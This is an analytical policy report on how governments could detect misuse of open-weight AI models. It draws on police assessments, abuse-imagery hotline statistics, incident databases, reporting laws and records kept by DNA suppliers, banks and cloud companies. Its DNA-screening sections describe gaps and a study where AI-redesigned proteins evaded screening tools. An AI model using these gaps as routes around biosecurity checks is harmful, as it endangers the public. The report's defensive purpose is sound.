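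Police assessments mostly concern AI in general too. Europol, the European Union's police agency, concluded in a 2025 assessment that AI and other new technologies were accelerating organised crime. In December 2024 the FBI warned that criminals were using AI-generated text, images, audio and video to make fraud more convincing, but it didn't distinguish between open and closed models. Victims seldom know what software a fraudster used, so reports from the public can't support a more specific warning.

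The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AISI describes companies compressing models, and sometimes publishing them, so that they run on devices as small as smartphones. Based on what the technology allows, AISI thinks criminal use is likely to grow as these products spread. ITPro's *Law enforcement needs to fight fire with fire on AI threats* reports that researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, found criminals already exploiting new Chinese open-weight models with weaker safeguards. The researchers published this in 2025, when the forum evidence still pointed mainly to closed models, so their warning may describe an early trend among fairly capable offenders.

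### Use by armed forces and security agencies

Much of the public evidence that states use open-weight models comes from documents that those states or their researchers published. In November 2024, Reuters reported on a paper by Chinese researchers, some of them at the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science. The researchers had adapted an early Llama model with about 100,000 records of military dialogue to make a chatbot for gathering intelligence and supporting decisions. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company called this use unauthorised. The paper is strong evidence of which model the researchers used, because they named it, but it doesn't show that any army unit adopted the chatbot.

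Procurement notices come closer to showing adoption. In October 2025, Reuters reported finding a dozen tenders issued that year by Chinese military bodies that mentioned DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Qwen. A tender shows that someone intended to buy a system, but not that the system worked or reached a battlefield. Armed forces also don't publish every purchase, so these tenders can't show how much of the Chinese military's AI runs on DeepSeek.

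American agencies have access to open-weight models as well. The Atlantic Council reports that the software company Palantir has announced a system with Nvidia for running Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron models on infrastructure that US government agencies control. The agencies would own the resulting weights. Meta had already made Llama available to American national security agencies and their contractors in November 2024.

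The agencies don't consider any of this misuse, and whether another government agrees depends largely on whose agencies they are. These cases matter for monitoring because they show that a licence doesn't stop a state from adapting an open-weight model. The LAMEHUG malware's use of Qwen is better evidence of harm, since the malware was used in an operation against a real target.

An intelligence agency could add a lot to the evidence on a rival military's use of open-weight models by intercepting that military's communications or recruiting someone who works on its systems. The agency would probably not publish its findings, because naming the model might reveal the source.

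### AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery

The best-documented misuse of open-weight models is the generation of child sexual abuse images. The images themselves are illegal in the UK, so an investigator who finds one has evidence of a crime without seeing the prompt or knowing who made it. Offenders also share the images, hotlines search for them, and police who identify an offender usually seize the computer, which may hold the model.

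The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, runs one of the main hotlines. Unlike most researchers, it has legal permission to view, assess and keep child sexual abuse material, and it works with companies and the police to get the material removed. Its count for 2025 comes from its report *Harm without limits* (2026). The comparisons with 2024 and the overall totals come partly from two other IWF publications, *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) and *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), and from The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026).

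| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI imagery | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| Realistic AI images and videos | About 7,040 | 8,029 | +14% |
| AI videos | 13 | 3,443 | +26,385% |
| All confirmed reports of abuse imagery | 291,730 | 312,030 | +7% |

The growth rate depends heavily on the unit counted. A report can contain one image or hundreds, so the number of reports can more than double while the number of images and videos rises by only 14 per cent. The figure of 26,385 per cent is correct, but it mainly reflects how little realistic AI video existed in 2024. If the total of 8,029 includes all the videos, the number of still images fell by about a third. Offenders may have moved from images to video, or the IWF may have received different reports.

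AI material is still a small part of what the IWF handles. The 491 reports were 0.16 per cent of all confirmed reports in 2025. The share is higher for video. IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* records 63,682 videos confirmed as criminal, and the AI videos would make up about 5 per cent of them. The IWF placed 65 per cent of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43 per cent of the other videos.

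These counts can't be converted into numbers of offenders or victims. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* warns that its figures don't necessarily represent unique individuals, since one person may make a large set of images of the same child.

The newest figures come from Report Remove, a service the IWF runs with the helpline Childline that lets under-18s in the UK report sexual images of themselves. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* records 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, more than the 397 in all of 2025. Some of these images may come from ordinary editing software, and greater awareness of the service may explain part of the increase.

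### How investigators connect the images to open models

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) calls open-source models "the tool of choice" for offenders who make AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Its analysts have seen members of dark-web communities warn one another against hosted services because the company running the service might identify them, and some forums ban people who use such services. In December 2025 the analysts found 202 specialised image models on a single forum. These findings are much better evidence that offenders prefer open models than anything available for fraud or hacking.

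It is an expert judgement, though, not a measured share. The people on these forums are also unusually concerned about anonymity. A teenager who uses a phone app to make a fake nude image of a classmate may not know which model the app runs, and that model could be open or closed.

Some image files contain embedded metadata naming the model and software that produced them, which lets an investigator identify the model without finding the computer that made the image. This metadata is often missing, so the images that have it may come disproportionately from careless offenders.

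The IWF also can't observe models and images that stay on private devices or pass through encrypted networks. It undercounts realistic AI images too, because analysts can sometimes recognise an image as synthetic only when they know the real victim and know that the event never happened. As models improve, a hotline could record more AI images as photographs, and its AI count could fall while the harm grew.

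A prosecution can name the model allegedly used to make abuse images, as in *United States v. Anderegg*. In May 2024 the US Department of Justice announced charges against a Wisconsin man who, prosecutors alleged, had made such images with Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model. Police searched his computers after Instagram reported his account for sending images to a child. The model's developer had no part in detecting him. If he had kept the images to himself, Instagram might not have reported him and police might not have searched his computers.

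One person's case shows which steps have to succeed before a self-hosted model appears in court papers, but not how many others use Stable Diffusion. Even a large police operation may not lead to the model being named publicly. In February 2025, Europol announced that an operation in 19 countries against people who shared AI-generated abuse material had led to 25 arrests and the seizure of 173 devices, but the announcement didn't name the model.

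The law affects how many such cases there will be. The IWF notes that a US district court found that the Constitution may protect private possession of AI-generated abuse images, but not making them. If higher courts agree, American police will have fewer grounds to search someone who hasn't shared anything. By contrast, the IWF said in its March 2026 report that it expected the UK Parliament to pass a bill within weeks that would make it a crime to make, possess or supply a model designed to produce such images. Police would have to identify the model to bring a charge, because the model file itself would be illegal. Court records could then become the most reliable list of open-weight models used in a serious crime.

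### Secrecy, delay and missing records

For most other crimes, police have little reason to find out which model an offender used. Someone who lies to steal a pensioner's savings is guilty of fraud whether they wrote the messages with Llama, ChatGPT or no model at all. Victims can't name the model when they report the crime, and an officer who has bank transfers and a confession may never look for it. Computer Weekly reports that 90 per cent of crimes involve some digital evidence, so forensic staff already have many devices to examine.

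Even cases in which police find a model are hard to count without a common record. Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* describes a 2025 proposal for a national taskforce that would collect data from across British policing and log how criminal groups use AI, which suggests that nobody was doing this systematically. The researchers also wanted evaluators to use police intelligence to test whether AI models help with requests that real criminals make.

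A useful police form would need separate entries for "no model found" and "nobody looked". Suppose police close 1,000 fraud cases and record an open-weight model in ten. If forensic staff searched for models in all 1,000, at least 1 per cent of the cases involved one. If they searched in only 50, they found models in 20 per cent of those, but they probably chose those cases because they already suspected AI.

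Court evidence also arrives late. An offender might start using a model in January 2026, have his computer seized by police that October and stand trial in late 2027. The public would then learn which model he used nearly two years after he started. By then, developers would have released several stronger ones. Intelligence can be much faster, but the officials who have it may be unable to share it with the people who test models or decide policy.

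Outsiders can do little to check an intelligence assessment. Events that an agency calls almost certain should happen at least 19 times in 20, but testing this requires a list of past judgements, each precise enough to be right or wrong. A prediction that AI will make intrusions "more effective" is hard to score. An agency could predict, for instance, that British police will confirm the use of a self-hosted model in at least five serious intrusions by the end of 2027, and then publish the result without revealing a source. A parliamentary committee with security clearance could examine the secret evidence behind the prediction.

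## AI incident databases and mandatory incident reports

Police and intelligence agencies keep most of their evidence secret, but any government can search public incident databases for free. These databases gather cases from many countries in a common format. However, their compilers rely mainly on press reports, and journalists often can't find out which model a criminal used.

### How an event becomes an entry

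The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database (AIID). Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or other public document, and an editor decides whether it describes an incident. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. The editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. If a scammer uses AI software to clone someone's voice and a bank employee stops the payment at the last moment, the event counts as near harm. A laboratory demonstration of the same software normally counts only as an "issue".

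Editors of the AI Incident Database attach all the documents about an event to one entry, so ten articles about one scam should add only one incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents, and a later count of incidents reached 1,600. Harm may not have grown at the same rate, because the total also depends on how many people submit documents and on what editors accept. The database describes its criteria as a growing set of rules.

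The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to compile its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards AI-related events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which led to harm, and hazards, which could plausibly lead to it. The harms include injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment.

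About 1,000 AI-related events a day produce around ten entries, although the same page also gives the number as 30. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* gives roughly 330 a month, which fits the lower figure. Another language model writes each entry's summary from three news articles when the event is added. If investigators identify the model involved in the incident months later, the original summary won't include it.

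The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID) rather than collecting its own, so adding its incidents to AIID's would count the same events twice. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes how a language model sorts 1,600 AIID incidents by risk, cause, type of harm and severity. Staff have spot-checked the results but haven't completed a systematic validation.

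In September 2024 MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, set up a scheme for sharing AI incidents that companies might not want to publicise. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes a community of trusted contributors who exchange anonymised data. According to MITRE, anyone can submit an incident, and MITRE then considers giving the submitter's organisation access to the shared data. The scheme mainly concerns attacks on organisations' AI systems, so it is poorly suited to recording cases such as a fraudster using a downloaded model to write emails.

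| Collection | Main source | Published size | Information about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Public documents that people submit | About 1,600 incidents | Product or model, if known |
| AIM | News articles | About 10 or 30 new entries a day | Not among the main fields the OECD lists |
| MIT tracker | AIID | The same 1,600 incidents | Adds risk and harm categories to AIID's entries |
| MITRE's scheme | Organisations that submit incidents | No total in its 2024 or 2026 updates | May include the affected AI components |

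MITRE also publishes case studies, and *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 20 new ones. MITRE's case studies include realistic exercises by security testers as well as attacks on real victims, so this figure is not a count of real attacks.

### Finding open-weight models in the entries

The AI Incident Database (AIID) has a field called "Implicated systems", where editors enter the product or model if they know it, along with a broader class such as "Chatbots" or "Large language models". The guide's list of preferred terms has no term for open-weight models. Another classification listed by the database has a field called "Known AI Technology", but readers can't tell from the type of technology whether a model's weights are public.

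Atherton and McGregor give no count of entries that name an open-weight model. A researcher could download the database and search it for names such as Llama, Qwen and Stable Diffusion. Editors don't have to fill in missing system names when they update an older entry for another reason, so the researcher would have to read the articles attached to older entries that lack them.

Three cases show how much the search could establish:

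- The LAMEHUG malware contained the full name of a Qwen model, so an editor could record an open-weight model with confidence.
- The attacker who broke into more than 600 Fortinet firewalls used DeepSeek, apparently through a hosted service. An entry that simply named DeepSeek would look the same if he had run the model himself.
- The guide's example of a well-written title concerns AI-generated errors in a bankruptcy motion by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The title names the firm and the case but no model.

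Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to guess the developer from its popularity or the style of the output. This keeps false attributions out of the database, but it also means many entries can't be classed as open or closed. A count of the named models would probably over-represent famous products, since a victim or journalist is more likely to recognise ChatGPT than a modified copy of Qwen.

The databases can also differ in what they count as an incident. In its entry on two WormGPT products, AIM counted a researcher's tests as an incident, whereas AIID would normally treat them as an issue. A government comparing the two databases would need to reclassify such cases before treating a difference in totals as a difference in harm.

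### Missing cases and duplicates

Atherton and McGregor expect the AI Incident Database to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. The types of incident it contains are consistent with that. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that around half of the reported incidents involved systems for generating video, voices or images. Its *AI Incident Tracker* attributed most of the recent incidents involving malicious actors to fraud, scams or targeted attacks, and very few to cyberattacks. Yet Anthropic alone studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking in a single year. Hacking may be under-reported because victims don't always learn that the attacker used AI, whereas a fake video of a politician is public by design.

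The same bias affects trends. The OECD has sorted AIM's entries into 14 themes, including child safety and cyberattacks, and tracked each theme's share of media coverage over time. A falling share could mean that incidents fell, that another subject became more newsworthy, or that editors lost interest in a crime that had become routine.

Duplicate entries inflate the totals. AIM adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. An arrest in March and a trial in November could therefore produce two entries for one crime. AIID avoids most duplicates by attaching later articles to the original entry, but its rules sometimes allow one entry for a whole campaign and another for a notable event within it.

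Researchers can sometimes use the overlap between two databases to estimate how many cases are in neither. Suppose AIID contained 100 frauds, AIM contained 200, and 50 were in both. AIID would then include a quarter of AIM's frauds. If it also included a quarter of all frauds, there would be 400 in total, 150 of them in neither database. But if 40 of AIM's entries were unnoticed duplicates, AIM would contain only 160 distinct frauds, and with the same overlap the estimate should have been 320.

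The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. AIID and AIM both rely heavily on the press, so they are likely to include the same widely reported frauds and miss the same unreported ones. The estimate would therefore usually be too low. Hotline or police records would make a better second list, because they can include cases that never became news.

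Such a comparison can achieve more when the sources are better, as in aviation. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study estimating that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports in the database and added details to another 7 per cent that others had filed. By contrast, Bengio and colleagues found in 2026 that systematic data on the frequency and severity of criminal uses of AI remained limited.

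### Mandatory reports to governments

Laws can require companies to report incidents that they would rather keep private. The main rules for general-purpose models set different deadlines:

| Rule | Who reports | When the first report is due |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
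| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
| The EU's AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay; the code of practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

California gives developers 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it, according to the text of the law published by Counsel Stack. They report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and urgent cases go to an appropriate authority such as the police. CalMatters (2025) reported that fines under the law can reach $1 million per violation.

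SB 53 clearly covered few companies at first. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers on 26 January 2026. The law's threshold, like the size cut-off in the 2023 executive order, excludes the small image models that people use to make abuse images.

SB 53 requires reports only of "critical safety incidents". These include harm from a catastrophic risk, which roughly means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. They also include a death or injury caused by a model that has escaped control or by unauthorised access to a model's weights. Unauthorised access hardly applies to an open-weight model, because the developer lets anyone download the weights. A payroll fraud wouldn't fall into any of these categories.

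The EU AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly than California does, including a single death, serious damage to property and violations of fundamental rights. Open-weight models with systemic risk aren't exempt from reporting. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, so it should cover more open-weight models.

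China's 2023 rules on generative AI place reporting duties on companies that provide a service. According to Wei and Heim, these companies must give users a way to report problems and must tell the government about illegal content. A person running a downloaded model for their own use isn't providing a service.

The public will see little of what developers report. California exempts individual reports from its public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature an annual report with anonymised, combined information. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first as due on 1 January 2027. Because the law covers so few companies and sets such a high threshold, that report could contain no incidents even if people often misused open-weight models. In the EU, developers report to the AI Office and, where appropriate,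 national authorities, but they don't have to publish the reports.

### What a developer could report about copies it can't see

A developer can't report an incident it never discovers. Suppose someone uses a downloaded model in a deadly attack in March. Police find the model on a computer in November and tell its developer on 1 December. Under California's rule, the developer would have until 16 December to report, and much of its report would repeat what the police had told the developer.

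The developer could still confirm which version the police had found, disclose whether its own tests had shown the dangerous ability, and search its hosted service for similar requests. It could also look for modified copies on public platforms and share download figures.

A reporting deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident may discourage developers from searching forums and hosting platforms for misuse, since they may have to report what they find. Governments could reduce this problem by asking developers how they look for misuse of downloaded copies of their models. CalMatters notes that large developers in California must already publish how they respond to critical safety incidents, so they could include their answers in the same document.

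SB 53 covers incidents involving a developer's own frontier models, and a developer might argue that a copy someone else has retrained is no longer its model. Wei and Heim describe how companies used a similar gap in data breach laws. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their reporting rules, and companies then failed to report breaches in which the thief had also stolen the key. In states that closed the gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent.

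Reports from other people could fill some of the gaps. California's law also requires the state to let members of the public report incidents, according to the copy published by Sidley. But a self-hosted model has no retailer or service provider to receive complaints, and few people may complain to the government instead. Wei and Heim cite a European survey of consumers who had reported a faulty product, in which 81 per cent had told the retailer or service provider and only 10 per cent had told a government agency.

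CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* recommends combining mandatory and voluntary reports. CSET has also proposed a standard template that includes technical data. For open-weight models, the most useful technical entries would be the model's name, where it ran, and how the person reporting the incident knew these details.

### Why aviation reporting works

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million voluntary reports since 1975. A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway can report it to NASA, which runs the system but doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes the pilot's name, and with some exceptions the regulator can't use the report to punish anyone. Wei and Heim attribute the system's success to these protections and to the industry's early involvement in its design.

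Companies may not join a reporting system even if it copies this design. American railways have a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. AI developers might be just as reluctant, since they compete fiercely and already keep much technical information from one another.

Aviation's approach of protecting people who report incidents is better suited to accidents involving self-hosted models than to criminal use. A pilot saw what happened, knows which aircraft was involved and wants flying to be safe. When a fraudster uses a self-hosted model, only the fraudster sees the prompts, and a promise of anonymity won't persuade him to report himself. But a hospital whose self-hosted model gave a doctor the wrong dose would know which model it was running and might report the error if it didn't fear punishment.

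Accident reports could provide useful lessons even when nobody was hurt. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1 per cent caused major harm. A system that recorded only major harm would have missed more than 99 per cent of these incidents. California's reporting threshold excludes most near misses, so a voluntary system would have to collect them.

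Incidents involving medical devices are also easier to trace to a manufacturer. Manufacturers submit about 90 per cent of the reports in the main American database, because the law requires them to. A hospital can read the manufacturer's name on a faulty pump and complain to the company, which can then report the fault. A fraudulent email written with an AI model doesn't name the model, so the recipient doesn't know which developer to complain to.

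Aviation authorities know roughly how many flights take place, so they can calculate accidents per million flights, but nobody knows how often people run open-weight models. If reported incidents doubled while use tripled, the rate per use would have fallen by a third, but a government with only the incident count would see an increase.

Pesticides may be a closer comparison than aircraft because a pesticide manufacturer, like the developer of an open-weight model, doesn't see how each customer uses its product. Wei and Heim describe a network of farm workers, doctors, poison centres, laboratories and state governments that report harm and share data. A similar network for open-weight models could include abuse-image hotlines, police laboratories and companies that investigate computer break-ins. They would find it harder to identify the model involved than a doctor does to identify a pesticide,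 which is often possible from its container or a blood test.

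## Records kept by suppliers, cloud companies and banks

Someone planning a crime with a self-hosted model may leave no record of the planning but may still have to order DNA, buy chemicals, rent processors or move money. Each step involves a business that keeps records of its customers, and these are chokepoint records. NTIA's template for weapons partly depends on such records because one of its two indicators is where a person can get the materials.

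| Business | What it can see | Who may receive a report |
|---|---|---|
| DNA supplier | The sequence, the customer's identity and the delivery address | Police or a designated agency |
| Chemical seller | The product, the quantity and the buyer's explanation | Police or a national contact point |
| Cloud company | The account, the hardware rented and the amount of network traffic | Police, usually after a legal request |
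| Bank | The payer, the recipient and the amount | The national financial intelligence unit |

A DNA supplier sees the same order whether the customer got the sequence from Claude, from Qwen or from a journal article. Such records are therefore equally useful for every model, but they rarely show whether the customer used a model, or which one.

### DNA orders

A laboratory can send a supplier a DNA sequence as text and receive the molecule by post. In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Murphy, Wheeler and Horvitz call this step a choke point because it is where a digital design becomes physical. Laboratory trials can't test this step when researchers give participants their materials.

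DNA suppliers that screen their orders check both the sequence and the customer. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* describes the usual procedure. The supplier verifies the customer's identity when they open an account, and the payment method and delivery address when they place an order. Software then looks for sequences of concern, meaning stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If it finds one, staff ask who will use the DNA and why, since the customer may have a legitimate use for it, such as vaccine research.

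If the answer is unconvincing, the supplier should refuse the order and, when appropriate, report it. The government's job is to investigate whether a criminal is behind the order, according to *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*. If a supplier refuses an order without reporting it, it may be the only one that knows, and the customer can try another supplier whose staff won't know about the refusal.

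Many large DNA suppliers screen orders voluntarily, but coverage has gaps. In 2006 someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that hadn't vetted them adequately (*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*). The advocacy group ARI (2026) reported tests in which several American companies shipped fragments of dangerous viruses to home addresses without asking questions. A company that asks no questions has nothing to report, so the suppliers with the weakest screening contribute the least evidence. Screening in one country isn't enough either. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* says about 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, and warns that customers could order from whichever country is most permissive.

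The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) adds that disclosures should leave criminals unsure which suppliers might let an order through. This limits what a government can publish, because a table of each supplier's test results would help criminals choose where to order.

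### The test with AI-redesigned proteins

Screening software looks for similarity to known threats, so a protein with a similar structure but a different sequence might get past it. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025). They used open-source AI software to redesign hazardous proteins, then ran the results through the screening tools that DNA suppliers use. According to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, the researchers generated more than 75,000 variants, and the tools didn't catch them consistently.

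*The Paraphrase Project* recounts how the researchers worked with four DNA synthesis companies to test and improve the software. GlobalSpec reported that the patched tools caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial. The designs were computer predictions and nobody knows how the proteins would behave, so the remaining 3 per cent isn't an estimate of how often an attack would succeed. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* makes the same point and notes that the companies shipped their fixes before the study came out.

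The study showed a weakness in screening, not that anyone had exploited it. A patch can increase the number of flagged orders even if customers' orders haven't changed, so analysts need to know which software version produced each count. A supplier that has kept its old orders can also run them through the patched software to look for anything the earlier version missed.

### American and British rules on DNA

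On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national DNA screening policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use NIST-verified software to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of a DNA or RNA sequence. They must also check who their customers are, report any orders the software flags, and keep their records for at least eight years.

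Under the policy, the American government should learn much more about suspicious orders. Verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns they can't resolve. NIST will test the screeners and suppliers instead of accepting their assurances. But NIST's work depends on funding, and a future administration can change the policy.

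The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, including people working alone at home. A supplier with both kinds of customer may screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes critics who found other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worried about people ordering short pieces of DNA from several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but doesn't require them to.

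Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would extend DNA synthesis screening beyond federally funded buyers. In mid-November, NTI was still urging Congress to merge the bills and pass the combined version. In June, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter published by FAI that calls for compulsory screening. ChinaTalk notes that the cost falls mainly on DNA suppliers, so AI companies can easily support the measure. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed, which is more telling.

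Britain has relied on guidance. DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024) sets baseline expectations for everyone who supplies, uses or transfers synthetic DNA. In August 2026 ministers were considering a law, according to unnamed sources in The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). One option would require checks on whether customers are legitimate, and reports to the authorities.

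### Chemical sales

Sellers of some chemicals already have a legal duty to report suspicious customers. A 2019 EU regulation on ingredients for home-made explosives requires shops and online marketplaces to report a suspicious purchase within 24 hours, even if they refuse the sale. Britain's Poisons Act imposes a similar duty, and members of the public need a licence to buy the most dangerous substances. The United States requires reports of suspicious orders for chemicals used to make illegal drugs, but has relied mostly on voluntary reports for explosives ingredients.

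These reports depend on staff judging that a purchase is suspicious, for example because the customer wants far more of a product than a household could use, insists on paying cash, or can't say what it is for. These signs don't indicate whether the customer used AI. A model might even reduce the number of reports by helping someone prepare a convincing explanation or by suggesting an ingredient that isn't on the list, so a fall in reports is weak evidence that fewer people are trying to make explosives.

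The May 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, left records of both chemical shipments and AI use. Federal prosecutors alleged that an associate had shipped the bomber about 180 pounds of ammonium nitrate, and that records from an AI chat application showed the bomber had researched explosives. If he had used a self-hosted model, the shipments would have left the same records, but evidence of his AI use would have depended on what his devices had saved.

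### Rented processors

A cloud company's customer records are only as reliable as its identity checks. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of all their foreign customers and keep their names, addresses, payment details and network addresses. The proposal would also have required the companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

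The proposal based its identity checks on a 2021 executive order and its training reports on President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The department had not issued a final rule by mid-2025.

The proposal would have missed much of the misuse of open-weight models even if the department had adopted it in full. It didn't cover American customers, and its reporting requirement applied only to training. A foreign fraudster who rented a server to run a downloaded model would have had to prove their identity, but the cloud company would not have had to report what they were running.

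Besides the account details, a cloud company can usually measure how busy a server's processors are and how much data it sends and receives. If a new server downloads 64 gigabytes from Hugging Face and its graphics processors then become busy, the customer has probably installed a model, as thousands of ordinary businesses do. The company may know which model it is if the customer picks a ready-made installation from the company's catalogue. Some cloud companies also rent out machines that encrypt data even while processing it, so the company can't read it.

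### Bank reports

American banks generally have to report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial intelligence unit, usually within 30 days of detecting them. Financial institutions filed about 4.6 million of these suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year.

In November 2024, FinCEN warned that criminals were using deepfakes (AI-generated images, audio or video that imitate real people or documents) to get through banks' identity checks and open accounts for stolen money. It asked banks to add the label "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" to reports about such cases so that analysts can find them with a single search.

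A count of the label's uses would show how often bank staff suspected a deepfake. It would leave out fake photographs that staff didn't detect, and it could rise because the alert taught staff what to look for. The label also doesn't cover most fraud that uses a language model. When a victim sends $20,000 to a romance scammer, the bank sees the payment but not the messages that led to it.

Bank records can also overstate the use of closed models relative to open-weight ones, because the AI use they show is mostly payments for hosted services. A ChatGPT subscription appears on a card statement under OpenAI's name, but a free download from Hugging Face doesn't appear at all, and the graphics card used to run the model looks like any other purchase from a computer shop.

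### Inferring misuse from flagged orders

It is tempting to treat the number of flagged DNA orders as an indicator of attempted misuse. An example with invented numbers shows why that fails. Suppose suppliers receive a million orders in a year, ten of them malicious. Screening flags 90 per cent of the malicious orders and 1 per cent of the others:

flags = 0.9 × 10 + 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,009

Only nine of those flags, about one in 1,100, are for malicious orders. If attempts double to 20 the following year and suppliers again receive a million orders, the expected number of flags rises by nine, to about 10,018. But the number of false alarms varies by chance from year to year, with a standard deviation of about 100, so an increase of nine is too small to detect. Malicious orders would have to rise from ten to about 230 to raise the expected total by even two standard deviations.

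The 1 per cent rate is plausible. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* reports a trial of the screening system SecureDNA on more than 150,000 real sequences from suppliers in the United States, Europe and China. The system matched 0.85 per cent of them to a controlled organism or a human virus. About half of these matches were to unregulated viruses that can infect people, which some suppliers want to know about anyway. Many such matches identify the sequence correctly and are false alarms only because the customer means no harm, which even better software can't determine from the sequence.

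### Following up and sharing records

Investigating flagged customers does more to reveal a trend than flagging more of them. Suppose staff can clear 99.9 per cent of the innocent customers in the example, and mistakenly clear one of the nine malicious ones. About 18 customers would remain, ten innocent and eight malicious. If attempts doubled, the total would rise by eight to about 26, while chance variation would be only about four. One such rise could still be due to chance, but two or three years of them would be hard to explain that way.

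This work is expensive. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* reports that commenters on US guidance called manual review of false alarms the greatest cost of screening, because it requires expert staff. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites an average cost of £0.95 per gene-length order for checking that customers are legitimate. At that rate, checking a million orders would cost £950,000, or about £106,000 for each malicious order flagged in the example. That would be cheap if it stopped a serious attack, but a small supplier competing on price gets no reward for stopping one.

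Suppliers could learn more by comparing records. If someone buys part of a gene from each of three companies, each company sees only the part it sold. *A perspective and demonstration of an approach to screening synthetic nucleic acid* (Gemler, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2026) argues that screening short pieces one at a time isn't enough. It proposes also considering other pieces in the same order or in other orders, how much of a gene or genome the pieces cover together, and whether the customer seems likely to assemble them. Sharing records would also stop a customer refused by one supplier from starting afresh with another.

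Companies may hesitate to share such information if a customer could sue them for it. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* argues for a "safe harbor", a legal protection for suppliers that exchange information. American banks already have one for sharing suspicions about money laundering and terrorist financing.

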